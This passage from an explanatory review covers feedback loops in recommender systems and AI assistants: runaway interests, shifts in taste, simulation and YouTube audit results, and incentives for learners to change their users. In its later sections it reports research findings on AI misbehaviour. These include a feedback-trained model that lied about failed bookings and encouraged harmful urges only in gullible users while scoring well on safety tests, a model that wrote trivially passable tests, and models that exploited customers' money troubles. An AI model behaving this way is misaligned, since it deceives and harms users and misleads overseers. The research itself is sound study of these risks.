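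The paper also proves two theorems about nonlinear responses with noise. The first gives conditions under which interest eventually exceeds any bound, though it may come back. These require little more than some chance of a rise when interest is high and some chance of a fall when it is low. They are too mild to identify a runaway. Interest that always returns towards a fixed value also meets them if its noise is normally distributed, because an extreme shock will eventually occur.

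The second theorem shows that interest goes to plus or minus infinity if each change is bounded, high interest rises on average by at least some fixed amount, and low interest falls on average by at least that amount.

In the paper's simulations, a system shows a user five of 100 items in each round. About half the items are reinforcing, meaning that a click raises the user's interest by a fixed step of at most 0.01 and the absence of a click lowers it by the same step. For the other items, a click lowers interest and the absence of a click raises it. The probability of a click is a half when interest is zero and rises with interest. For a reinforcing item with a step of 0.01, a small interest takes about 139 showings to double on average. Over those showings, chance alone typically moves it by about 0.12, so an interest that starts at 0.1 may keep growing more positive or become negative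 and keep falling.

Every recommender that knew or learned the user's interests soon concentrated on about five items. Recommending items at random also let interests change without limit, but much more slowly, because each item appeared in only one round in 20.

Exploration, which means showing items other than the current favourites to learn about them, had mixed effects. Adding a lot of noise to the ranking slowed the runaway, but adding a little sped it up because the system came across items that reinforced themselves more strongly than its first choices.

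A growing catalogue helps more. If new items arrive at a steady rate, the system can limit how often it shows each one, but if growth keeps slowing, the average number of showings per item has to keep rising. In the simulations, an algorithm that always tried new items first almost stopped the runaway even when growth slowed over time. An algorithm with weaker exploration needed steady growth to do the same. With an algorithm that knew the user's interests exactly, the runaway continued even under steady growth. Exploration and new items both limit how often the user sees the same item, but neither changes how the user responds to it.

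### Tastes that turn towards what people see

The model above treats each item separately. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* instead describes tastes and items as arrows of length 1. The user's rating of an item is x·q, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. After the user sees an item,

x ← x + r(x·q)q

and the model then rescales x to length 1. Tastes turn towards an item the user likes and away from an item the user dislikes.

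If the system keeps showing the same item, the tangent of the angle between x and the nearer of q and −q falls by a factor of 1 + r each time. The table uses r = 0.1.

| Showings | User who likes the item: angle | Rating | User who dislikes it: angle | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60° | 0.50 | 120° | −0.50 |
| 10 | 34° | 0.83 | 146° | −0.83 |
| 25 | 9° | 0.99 | 171° | −0.99 |
| 50 | 1° | 1.00 | 179° | −1.00 |

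Showing everyone the same item therefore polarises the population, and two users who start at 89° and 91° end up opposite each other. Personalisation prevents this split, since each user can get an item they already like, but their tastes still move all the way to that item. If 1,000 users each get the closest of 20 items, at most 20 different tastes remain. The paper calls this local loss of variety "mode collapse".

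The analysis holds the recommendation fixed while tastes move, so the user changes faster than the recommender. The recommender's speed makes no difference here, because the item closest to the user at the start stays closest as the user turns towards it. A system that refitted after every view would therefore keep recommending the same item.

In this model, any item that the user likes even slightly will eventually get a rating near 1, and the total shortfall from perfect ratings stays bounded however long the system runs. An operator who looked only at ratings could not tell whether the system had found the user's tastes or changed them.

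The paper's remedy is to choose items at random, with carefully chosen weights. Suppose two items lie 30° to either side of the user's original taste and the system shows them equally often. Their pulls to either side cancel on average, and the user's taste stays near the original. If the items lie more than 45° to either side, the original taste becomes unstable, and the user turns towards one item and away from the other. The method requires the system to know the user's original taste. The proof also assumes that each new item affects the user less than the one before, because with a constant r the user's taste would keep fluctuating.

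### Amplification in a system that learns from clicks

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) object that treating items separately ignores that recommenders usually use a reaction to one item to predict reactions to similar ones. They study matrix factorisation, which gives each user and each item a list of numbers, chosen so that the product of a user's list and an item's list reproduces that user's past reaction to the item. In their version, the items' numbers stay fixed, and the system updates θ by gradient steps after each click or missed click. The system shows higher-scoring items more often but not exclusively.

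For an item with score s = θ·q, the system predicts that the user will like it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). In the model, the true probability is slightly higher than this if s is positive and slightly lower if s is negative. The difference is proportional to γs·exp(−s²) times the predicted probability of the less likely reaction, where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily the user is influenced. The paper calls this difference "drift", a word used in a different sense here.

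Kalimeris and colleagues prove that if the items vary in every direction, the only fixed point is θ = 0, where the system predicts a 50% chance of liking each item. That point is unstable. From any other start, each expected update increases the length of θ, whatever the learning rates, so slower learning only delays the amplification.

The result follows almost directly from the assumption that users respond to the current score before the system can update, and that their response is always more extreme than the system predicts. Its predictions therefore never catch up with their responses. The amplification may also become too slow to matter. Suppose there is one item with q = 1, and γ = 0.1. At a score of 0.7, the system predicts a 67% chance of a like and the true chance is 70%, so a gradient step of size 1 raises the score by 0.03. At a score of 3, the prediction is 95.3% and the true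 chance is only 0.0004 percentage points higher. Raising the score by another 0.1 would then take more than 24,000 such steps.

The researchers also tested a remedy on a large video recommender at Facebook. Reducing users' exposure to potentially objectionable content increased their engagement by up to 2%. In its own summary, Facebook (2021) described the overall effect on users' experience as positive. The remedy therefore need not reduce engagement, but the effect on engagement doesn't show whether tastes had been drifting before.

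### Users who react on purpose

People may notice that recommendations are changing them. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model users who click less when their opinions move too far from where they began. For a user without friends, a click on content with position θ changes the opinion x as follows:

x ← αx₀ + βx + (1 − α − β)θ

Here x₀ is the user's original opinion, x is the current opinion, and α and β are their respective weights. Without a click, the new opinion is (αx₀ + βx)/(α + β), which is closer to x₀ than x is.

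Suppose that α = 0.5, β = 0.3, and the platform keeps recommending content at 1 to a user whose original opinion x₀ is 0. If the user always clicks, their opinion x settles at 0.29. If the user instead halves the probability of clicking whenever x is at least 0.1 away from x₀, each click leads to at least one halving, because it moves x to at least 0.2. After ten clicks the probability is below one in a thousand, and x returns almost to 0 between clicks.

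Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that a user's probability of clicking tends to zero whenever the recommendations and the opinions of friends are far enough from the user's original opinion. The recommendations can still affect the user indirectly through friends who keep clicking. Because the probability never rises once it has fallen, the model settles instead of cycling. A user who resumed clicking after recovering could alternate between clicking and not clicking.

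In this analysis the platform is the slow side, since its recommendations don't change. If the platform instead quickly learned to match the user's current opinion, so that θ = x, even a user without friends who clicked on everything would return to their original opinion x₀, because the pull towards it would be the only force left. In this model, recommendations permanently change a lone user's opinion only if the platform keeps showing something the user does not already believe.

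Users can also act together. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models users whose clicks may differ from their real interests, and a system that compresses the clicks into the fewest dimensions that keep the error within a set limit. Suppose that 90 users watch only cooking videos and ten watch only chess. One dimension captures 90% of the variation in their clicks, so a system with a 12% error limit uses only that dimension and recommends no chess, even to the ten who want it. If ten of the cooking fans start clicking on chess as well, one dimension loses 17% of the variation. The system then has to add a second dimension, and it recommends chess to the chess fans.

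The table sets these models beside the earlier example of fatigue.

| Model | What moves faster | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| *Degenerate Feedback Loops*, with exact knowledge of interests | recommender | runs away if interest reinforces itself |
| *Preference Dynamics* | users, with a fixed item | tastes settle on the item or its opposite |
| Kalimeris and colleagues | users | preferences keep strengthening, ever more slowly |
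| Mollabagher and Naghizadeh | users, with fixed recommendations | clicking dies out and opinions mostly recover |
| Fatigue | recommender, if it learns more than twice as fast as fatigue fades | cycles |

### Simulations with repeated retraining

Chaney and colleagues showed in a simulation that behaviour can narrow even when tastes are fixed. Each of 100 users chose one item per round, and ten new items arrived every round. The recommender trained only once, after 50 rounds, in one version, while in another it retrained in each of 90 rounds on all the choices so far.

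The researchers paired each user with the user the system considered most similar, and measured the overlap in their choices as the share of items chosen by either that were chosen by both. They compared this with the overlap under ideal recommendations, because people with similar tastes should make some of the same choices. When the recommender was trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When it was retrained repeatedly, the overlap kept rising for every recommender except random choice, but users did not value their choices correspondingly more. Users who lost the most value tended to have become the most like their partners. In a preliminary test, reweighting the data to correct for the recommender's influence reduced the overlap and increased the value of users' choices.

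More recent simulations start from real purchases. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used 2,191 people's Amazon purchases, grouped into 1,561 product categories. It simulated 24 months of shopping and retrained each recommender every month on the latest four months of data. An adoption rate set the probability that a purchase came from the recommender's top 20 categories instead of the simulated user's own choice.

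The study measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if purchases are spread evenly and approaches 1 if nearly all go to one category. As adoption rose from none to full, individual users' purchases became more even, and their Gini coefficients fell by 11% to 35% depending on the recommender. But demand across all users became more concentrated under most recommenders.

A recommender can make each user's purchases more varied while concentrating total sales. Suppose that 100 users each buy only their own favourite product, and a recommender then leads all of them to spend half their money on the same bestseller. Every user now buys two products instead of one, but a single product accounts for half of all sales.

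Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, extended the work to music. They used purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm, covering 9,254 artists. They again simulated 24 months with monthly retraining, this time on all the data so far, except that in the second year they dropped simulated data more than twelve months old and kept the original records.

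The table compares full adoption with none at the end of the simulations.

| Data | Evenness of individual consumption | Concentration of total demand | Similarity between users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 study | higher with every recommender | collective diversity down by up to 28% | from 33% lower to 110% higher |
| Amazon, 2026 study | small changes, mostly towards higher | Gini coefficient up from 0.71 to 0.95 in the most extreme case | more than doubled with three of eight recommenders |
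| Last.fm, 2026 study | much higher with every recommender | small changes | at most about 15% higher |

The choice of algorithm therefore matters as much as whether a feedback loop exists. In the 2025 study, the recommender that concentrated sales the most suggested only the 20 most popular categories, so at full adoption nothing else sold. Another algorithm increased sales across the whole catalogue. In an example from the 2026 study, coffee sales rose 36% when adoption increased from 20% to 80%, while sales of electrical outlets fell 86%.

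The individual measure can mislead because it compares only items a user has already bought or played. Someone who alternates between two artists scores as perfectly even, higher than someone who samples 50 but has a favourite. On Last.fm, the most popular music gained almost no new listeners, and its extra plays came mainly from existing listeners. For one recommender, Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the apparent increase in variety to users dividing their attention differently among familiar music.

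The 2026 study also tracked the measures month by month, and the results changed the team's earlier interpretation. Higher adoption made individual consumption more even at first, but consumption became less even over time at every adoption rate. The researchers conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

However, the same decline occurred at an adoption rate of zero, where nobody follows the recommender, so part of it must come from the simulated users' own rules. When they choose for themselves, 40% of their options are currently popular items and another 40% are items they have often chosen before, so their habits reinforce themselves. Repeat purchases also accumulate in the records from which the study calculates the Gini coefficient. The effect of recommendations is the difference between the curves for different adoption rates, not the downward slope they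 share.

The concentration of total demand rose quickly at first and then levelled off, which looks more like settling than runaway growth. Neither study varied the retraining interval, although the 2025 paper identifies it as a likely influence. The studies' results for monthly retraining may not carry over to systems that update every minute.

### What happens on YouTube

Early audits of YouTube used bots that followed recommendations by a fixed rule, and found that the recommendations led to politically biased content. Studies of real viewing, however, found that people's consumption of radical videos did not, on average, increase over many months or during a long session.

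In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West use simulated users to offer an explanation. Blindly following recommendations leads to niche content, but most people, given a choice, avoid it because it has little value to them. The system then learns to recommend it less. A bot that accepts every recommendation doesn't give the system this negative feedback.

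In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) designed an audit that includes real users' choices. They selected 125 viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users, 93 from people who watched far-right channels and 32 from people who watched mostly centrist ones. For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations: one chose the first video in the sidebar, one chose a random video from the sidebar and one chose a random video from the homepage.

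The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos, on average, than the bot that copied the real person. The difference was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. It was about three times as large for homepage recommendations as for random choices from the sidebar. It did not change as the bots watched more videos.

A runaway is still possible when recommendations are more moderate than the user's tastes, because a learner that follows tastes as they become more extreme lags slightly behind them. Kalimeris and colleagues assume such a gap. The lack of any trend, both over these 60 videos and over the months that the studies of real viewing covered, is stronger evidence against a runaway.

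A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adapt. Bots with a history of far-right videos switched to watching moderate ones. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the earlier history contained 30 videos or 120. For someone who watches five videos a day, that would take about six days. Far-right recommendations lasted longer on the homepage, especially after the longer history. Users therefore see YouTube's recommendations adapt at two or more speeds.

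Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that users' preferences play the dominant role. But bots have no tastes, so the audit can't measure whether recommendations change what people want. The real histories may also reflect years of earlier recommendations, whose influence the researchers count as part of the person's preference. The results apply only to the period after YouTube substantially changed its algorithm in 2019.

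### Which instabilities have appeared outside simulations

Simulations and field evidence agree most clearly on the concentration of demand. According to Barlacchi and colleagues' 2025 paper, a controlled experiment by Lee and Hosanagar on an online retail platform found that recommendations based on other customers' purchases increased individual variety but reduced collective variety. The experiment shows the effect of adding a recommender, but not that retraining makes the concentration grow.

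The effect on individual variety is less consistent. The same paper cites studies, including a field experiment on Spotify, in which recommendations reduced the variety of what people listened to. It also cites some large experiments that found no short-term filter-bubble effect on political attitudes, and other research that found chains of recommendations led to more extreme content.

There is no comparable evidence of a runaway in tastes, and the YouTube results count against a fast one. A slow one would be hard to detect. Suppose the gain is 1.5, the recommender keeps up with its users, and tastes cover 1% of the distance to their settled state each week. Their distance from the fixed point would then double in about 2.7 years but grow by less than 7% during a three-month experiment. Mode collapse would be just as hard to observe, because it concerns what people want and not only what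 they watch.

None of these field studies reports a sustained cycle of exposure and fatigue. Most compare averages across many users, which would hide such cycles unless everyone grew tired of the same thing at the same time.

An experiment can also miss the effects of retraining if its groups share a model. When users who get recommendations and users who don't both supply training data, any shift the model learns from one group also reaches the other. The policing trial in Los Angeles had the same problem.

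## When a learner gains by changing its users

The learners in the running example and in most of the recommender models above change their users only as a side effect. Each update moves the model towards the current data, even if a different model would have produced data that are easier to fit. Other learners have an objective that includes their effect on the data. The performatively optimal model of the biased coin, for example, overstated the chance of heads because this made the coin more predictable.

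A recommender could gain in the same way. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider one that is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It could raise its score by learning to predict its users better or by making them more predictable.

### The argument and its premises

The argument that training can favour changing users runs as follows:

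1. The objective counts reward that arrives later.
2. The model's outputs change its users.
3. The changed users yield more reward.
4. Training therefore favours outputs that change users in this way.

Some deployed systems do count later reward. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, a site for collecting images, ranks its recommendations. Its models predict whether a user will open an image and how many saves, downloads and screenshots will follow in the same session, with later ones counting for less. The team chose these signals because they predict whether users keep coming back, and return visits are too rare and delayed to train on directly. The team also doubled the weight of training examples in which a user engaged with something unlike their established interests. In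 a live test, this raised the share of weekly users with at least two kinds of interest by 0.18%.

There is also experimental evidence that models change their users. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some versions of the chatbot behaved like a friend, with humour and personal disclosures, while others avoided this. In the first session, participants rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference had shrunk to 4 points. But sadness when conversations ended, a sign of attachment, was about 6 points higher with the friendly versions, and it grew over the month, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

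Whether a learner gains from such changes depends on what its objective measures. Ratings of the friendly versions fell, so a learner trained on ratings would have gained nothing from the growing attachment. A learner trained on return visits might have gained, because participants became more eager to seek AI companionship in future. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why a platform can gain more from some tastes than from others. The platform may have more content for them, or strong tastes may bring more engagement than mild ones.

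*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a temporary content-moderation campaign changed what users did. The recommender learned from the new behaviour, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign. But the campaign may have revealed interests that users already had, so the result doesn't show that their tastes changed.

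Even if changing users would raise the reward, the learner may never discover how during training. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if the behaviour would improve the score, and revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and experience. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.

### Horizon and response time

Learners that count later reward usually discount it, multiplying the reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is the discount factor. These weights add up to H = 1/(1 − γ), which is about how many steps ahead the learner takes into account.

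Suppose that users cover a fraction r of the distance to a new state in each step, so that their response time is T = 1/r steps. Pushing them there costs c per step, perhaps because the platform has to show items they currently like less. Once they have fully changed, they bring in an extra g per step. After k steps, the extra reward is g(1 − (1 − r)^k). Adding up the discounted gains and costs shows that the change pays if

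g(H − 1)/(H − 1 + T) > c

The fraction is the share of the eventual gain that counts in the learner's objective. The table uses steps of one day and a response time of 30 days.

| Discount factor γ | Horizon in days | Share of the gain that counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 23% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 77% |

A learner can therefore gain only from changes that begin to appear within its horizon, but the cutoff is gradual. At γ = 0.9, it still gains from a change that takes users about a month if the change eventually adds more than 4.3 times as much reward per day as the learner gives up to cause it. The horizon also depends on the length of a step. If each step is one video instead of one day, γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 videos, which a heavy user might watch in a day.

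The horizon is separate from the update rate η. A recommender that updates every minute could optimise for the next click or for next month's visits.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) proves a related result for a person with two possible sets of preferences. If the change is permanent and the changed person gives more reward on average in the long run, then changing them is optimal over a long enough horizon, because any one-off loss of reward eventually becomes negligible. In one of the paper's examples, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores each later one at +100. Exposing him therefore increases total reward over any horizon longer than two steps.

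A longer horizon can also make a recommender less likely to favour clickbait, which raises engagement now but erodes users' trust. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

### Selection among short-sighted learners

Setting the discount factor γ to 0 should hide the incentive, since later reward then has no weight. Krueger and colleagues found that an outer selection process, population-based training, can reveal it. This method trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate.

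Their simplest test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. The table gives its reward in each round.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. Constant cooperation would earn 0 per round and constant defection −0.5, but a learner with γ = 0 should defect because only the current round counts. Learners trained without selection did defect, but those trained with selection often came to cooperate, especially in large populations with short intervals between selection steps.

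This happened even when selection followed every round and considered only that round's reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated last time too, so it tends to score higher than a habitual defector. A similar correlation between past and present actions can mislead a single learner. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, with γ = 0 and no outer selection.

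They also simulated a news site. Showing an article always raised a user's interest in its topic, and users who saw topics they liked were more likely to return. Twenty learners predicted clicks and were selected for accuracy every ten steps. The researchers ran the experiment 20 times with and without this selection. Selection made accuracy improve faster. It also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster, and interests changed more overall. Users changed even without selection, because the simulation was designed that way. Among learners with equal accuracy, selection increased these changes only when accuracy was above 60%.

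One possible remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that when a learner changes its users, the next learner gets the benefit. Swapping brought cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma down to near its usual level in most settings, but it didn't work well on the simulated news site.

Companies run a similar outer loop when they give random groups of users different versions of a model and keep the version with the best retention. Wang and colleagues ran such tests for three to four weeks. One version, which penalised images that users quickly closed, improved the overall figures for the home page at first. Longer measurement showed worse retention among less active users, so the team set a different threshold for those users. The long outer horizon exposed a harm in this case, but the same procedure would also favour a version that raised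 retention by changing its users during the month, even if the model itself optimised only one session ahead. However, choosing among a handful of versions optimises retention much more weakly than training on it directly. Context swapping would mean moving users between versions every day, which would make it impossible to measure each version's effect on retention.

### Estimating and penalising changes in taste

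Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 that operators estimate how a recommender would change its users before deploying it. Their method trains a model on past recommendations and choices to infer each user's tastes and predict how those tastes will change. The operator can then simulate the same users under a new recommender.

The method evaluates the predicted changes by comparing them with "safe" ones. One score estimates how engaging the user's choices would have been under their original tastes, and the other uses the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. Penalised training adds these two scores to ordinary engagement, with equal weight. The table shows the results for simulated users, whose true tastes the researchers knew.

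| Recommender | Engagement under current tastes | Under original tastes | Under tastes shaped by random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender achieved the most engagement by shifting users to tastes that made their choices more predictable. Users ended up choosing things that would originally have had no value to them. The short-sighted recommender shifted users in the same direction, but not as far.

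The penalty reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%. The penalised recommender's high total is weaker evidence of benefit than it looks, because its training maximised that total. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that it rewarded manipulation. Random recommendations are not a neutral baseline, because they can change users' tastes too.

In practice, an operator would have to rely on the learned model of users. When the researchers trained recommenders inside that model, its estimates ranked them correctly but gave the unpenalised recommender a total of 7.17, when the true total was 3.36. An operator could therefore have told which recommender was worse, but not by how much.

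### Language models that single out susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters talked to these users, and another language model supplied their positive or negative reactions. After each round of conversations, training made well-received replies more likely. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. For example, the model learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed.

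In one experiment, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as taking drugs. Only 2% of them rewarded encouragement to act on these urges, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged these users and gave the others appropriate advice. Encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98%, but the model avoided this by treating the two groups differently. The trained model scored no worse on standard tests of flattery and toxicity than it had before training.

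Most of these behaviours exploit users as they already are. The closest case to changing them involved users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the simulation, users who tried it had a good experience and so gave higher ratings later. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. When they extended the training horizon from one or two steps to as many as ten, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. Their results are therefore much stronger evidence of short-term exploitation than of gradual changes in what users want.

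Two mitigations had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's test scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead talked users out of booking.

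In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models target susceptible people when a company's hidden instructions tell them to sell something. For each of 540 everyday decisions, they found which option a model preferred and then told it to promote the other. Fourteen of 15 models did so. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies. Twelve models used a customer's distress or money troubles to promote the company's option.

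The goal made the nine open models use customers' finances as leverage more often, and this increase was 10.4 percentage points larger when customers said money was tight than when they said it was no issue. These models already had the skill that Williams and colleagues' model acquired in training. The experiment doesn't show whether training on real users' reactions would lead models to use that skill without such instructions.

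### Which preferences should count

Bob would have rejected the exposure that made him a conspiracy theorist, but he now approves of it. No policy is best by both his earlier and later judgements. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose in such cases.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | the user's at each moment | favours moving users to states that score higher |
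| Final | the user's at the end | ignores earlier objections |
| Initial | the user's at the start | can lock in old preferences |
| Natural | the user's as they would have become without the system | gives up on improving that course |
| Constrained | the user's at each moment, with preferences developing as they would without the system | may permit almost nothing |
| Short-sighted | the user's at the next step only | still allows clickbait |
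| Privileged | one version of the user, chosen by the designer | the choice is itself disputed |
| Unanimous | every version must find the system at least as good as inaction | often only inaction qualifies |

Relying on users' initial preferences doesn't even prevent a system from influencing them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that served his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, even though he was unhappy.

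A natural objection is that all useful advice changes people. Education and therapy are valuable largely because they do, and Krueger and colleagues don't want to prevent changes that result from good arguments or evidence. Researchers sometimes influence people's judgements on purpose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), for example, studies how to bring people's stated preferences closer to the assumptions of the algorithm that learns from them. Carroll and colleagues accept the objection, and note that Bob's change can look desirable if the same numbers are given a different story. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) likewise treats alignment as underdetermined until someone decides which changing preferences should count.

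The objection is right that changing people is not wrong in itself, but the incentive can still cause harm. A good teacher changes pupils for their benefit, whereas a learner trained on engagement favours whatever change raises engagement. A change can do both. Pinterest's reward for new interests may broaden users' tastes, but the company adopted it because it expects broader tastes to bring people back.

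### Short horizons, penalties and consent

An objective with a short horizon does not count later reward. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to shorten the horizon without losing foresight. The learner optimises one step at a time, and an overseer scores each step by how useful it seems for the future. They prove that such a learner has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivially easy to pass. Under MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs.

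The method doesn't prevent flattery, which is rewarded within a single step. The learner may also still gain by misleading the overseer, and it misses good strategies that the overseer can't recognise as good. The overseer's score must not depend on what happened afterwards, and in one experiment the problem returned when it did. An operator who adjusted the scores to match retention figures would therefore risk bringing the incentive back.

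Penalties reduce the reward a learner gets from users who have changed. Unlike short horizons, they also discourage accidental changes. But they require a reliable estimate of users' tastes and a list of changes considered safe, and they penalize the learner for teaching users something useful if that change isn't on the list.

Consent could permit changes that a penalty would block, such as those a language student wants, but it is hard to know when to ask for it. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Consent given before a change may bind people to preferences they have outgrown, and the change itself may produce any consent given afterwards. First impressions are also a poor basis for consent. Participants in the chatbot trial liked the friendly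 versions best at the start, before their attachment had grown.

Clicks are even weaker evidence of consent, because people spend time on things they don't value. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) models users who want to steer a recommender that maximises viewing time. Suppose someone would watch a tempting video for ten minutes and a more valuable one for five. To make the valuable one worth recommending for the algorithm, the user has to refuse the tempting one more than half the time, giving up some immediate enjoyment with each refusal. Only users who look far enough ahead find this worthwhile, and the algorithm steers the rest. Shirali shows that even a signal that takes slight effort, such as an extra click to express disinterest, can greatly reduce how far ahead users need to look.

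## Assistants retrained on their users' reactions

Programmers who use an AI coding assistant accept or reject its suggestions many times a day, and chatbot users sometimes rate an answer with a thumb or heart icon. Several companies train their assistants on these reactions. This creates the same loop as in the running example, except that a modern assistant has several parts that change at different speeds.

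### Five clocks

| What changes | How quickly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context, the text the model is working from | seconds | a user's correction earlier in the conversation |
| Stored memory | between conversations | a saved note on how a user likes reports laid out |
| Weights, the model's parameters | hours to months | a nightly training run |
| Named releases | months | a new version number |
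| Users' habits | probably months to years | asking a chatbot for personal advice |

Context and memory usually change what an assistant does without changing its weights. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes an exception, a model that updates some of its weights as it reads a long text.

In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model's prompts and weights together. In each cycle, a second model first read failed attempts and proposed changes to the prompts. The researchers then kept the new prompts fixed for six weight updates before searching for better ones again. The prompts therefore changed less often than the weights, but they adapted to a new task sooner. On a path-finding puzzle, the combined method began to succeed after about 50 weight updates, while training the weights alone took about 250.

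Because the prompts held part of what the model had learned, its weights had to change less. At equal performance, the model's outputs were up to 70% closer to the original model's than after ordinary training, measured by KL divergence, which compares the two models' next-word probabilities. The model also remained better able to learn new tasks. In one run, where the task changed every 200 updates, ordinary training raised accuracy on the second task only from 18.5% to 21.1%, while the combined method reached 39.8%. However, the tasks were fixed sets of problems, so the data did not change in response to the model, as users' behavior might.

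A small extension of the running example adds that reaction. Let θ be the part of an assistant's behaviour that comes from its weights and m the part that comes from memory, so that users respond to the sum p = θ + m. Both parts move towards what users currently want, x:

dθ/dt = η(x − p)

dm/dt = μ(x − p)

Adding the two equations gives dp/dt = (η + μ)(x − p), so users face a single learner with rate η + μ. If memory is nine times as fast as the weights, it accounts for nine-tenths of the change, and deleting it would undo that much. Freezing the weights (η = 0) leaves the loop running, because memory alone can still adapt to a user and change what the user wants. But the loop's effects are then mostly limited to that user, since a memory usually belongs to one user while everyone shares the weights.

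Some methods deliberately move information from memory into weights. *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) updates a personal assistant's weights from the day's interactions while the user is idle. In a four-day test with a simulated user, the assistant kept 96.3% of its performance when the prompts left out all hints about the user's preferences. Deleting a stored note would no longer remove a preference learned this way.

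### Cursor Tab

Cursor is a code editor whose Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how the company behind Cursor trains the model on these choices. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and releasing a new version and collecting data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At the average rate, users make 25 to 33 million requests in that time.

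The company releases new versions frequently because of its training method, a policy gradient, which makes high-reward suggestions more likely and low-reward ones less likely. The method correctly estimates the best direction for an update only if the suggestions came from the version being updated, so after each update the company needs reactions to the new version. This resembles what Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call greedy deployment, but with millions of data points per step instead of one.

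Jackson and colleagues explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best to show a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The reward in actual use also takes into account the size of a suggestion and whether it leads to further ones.

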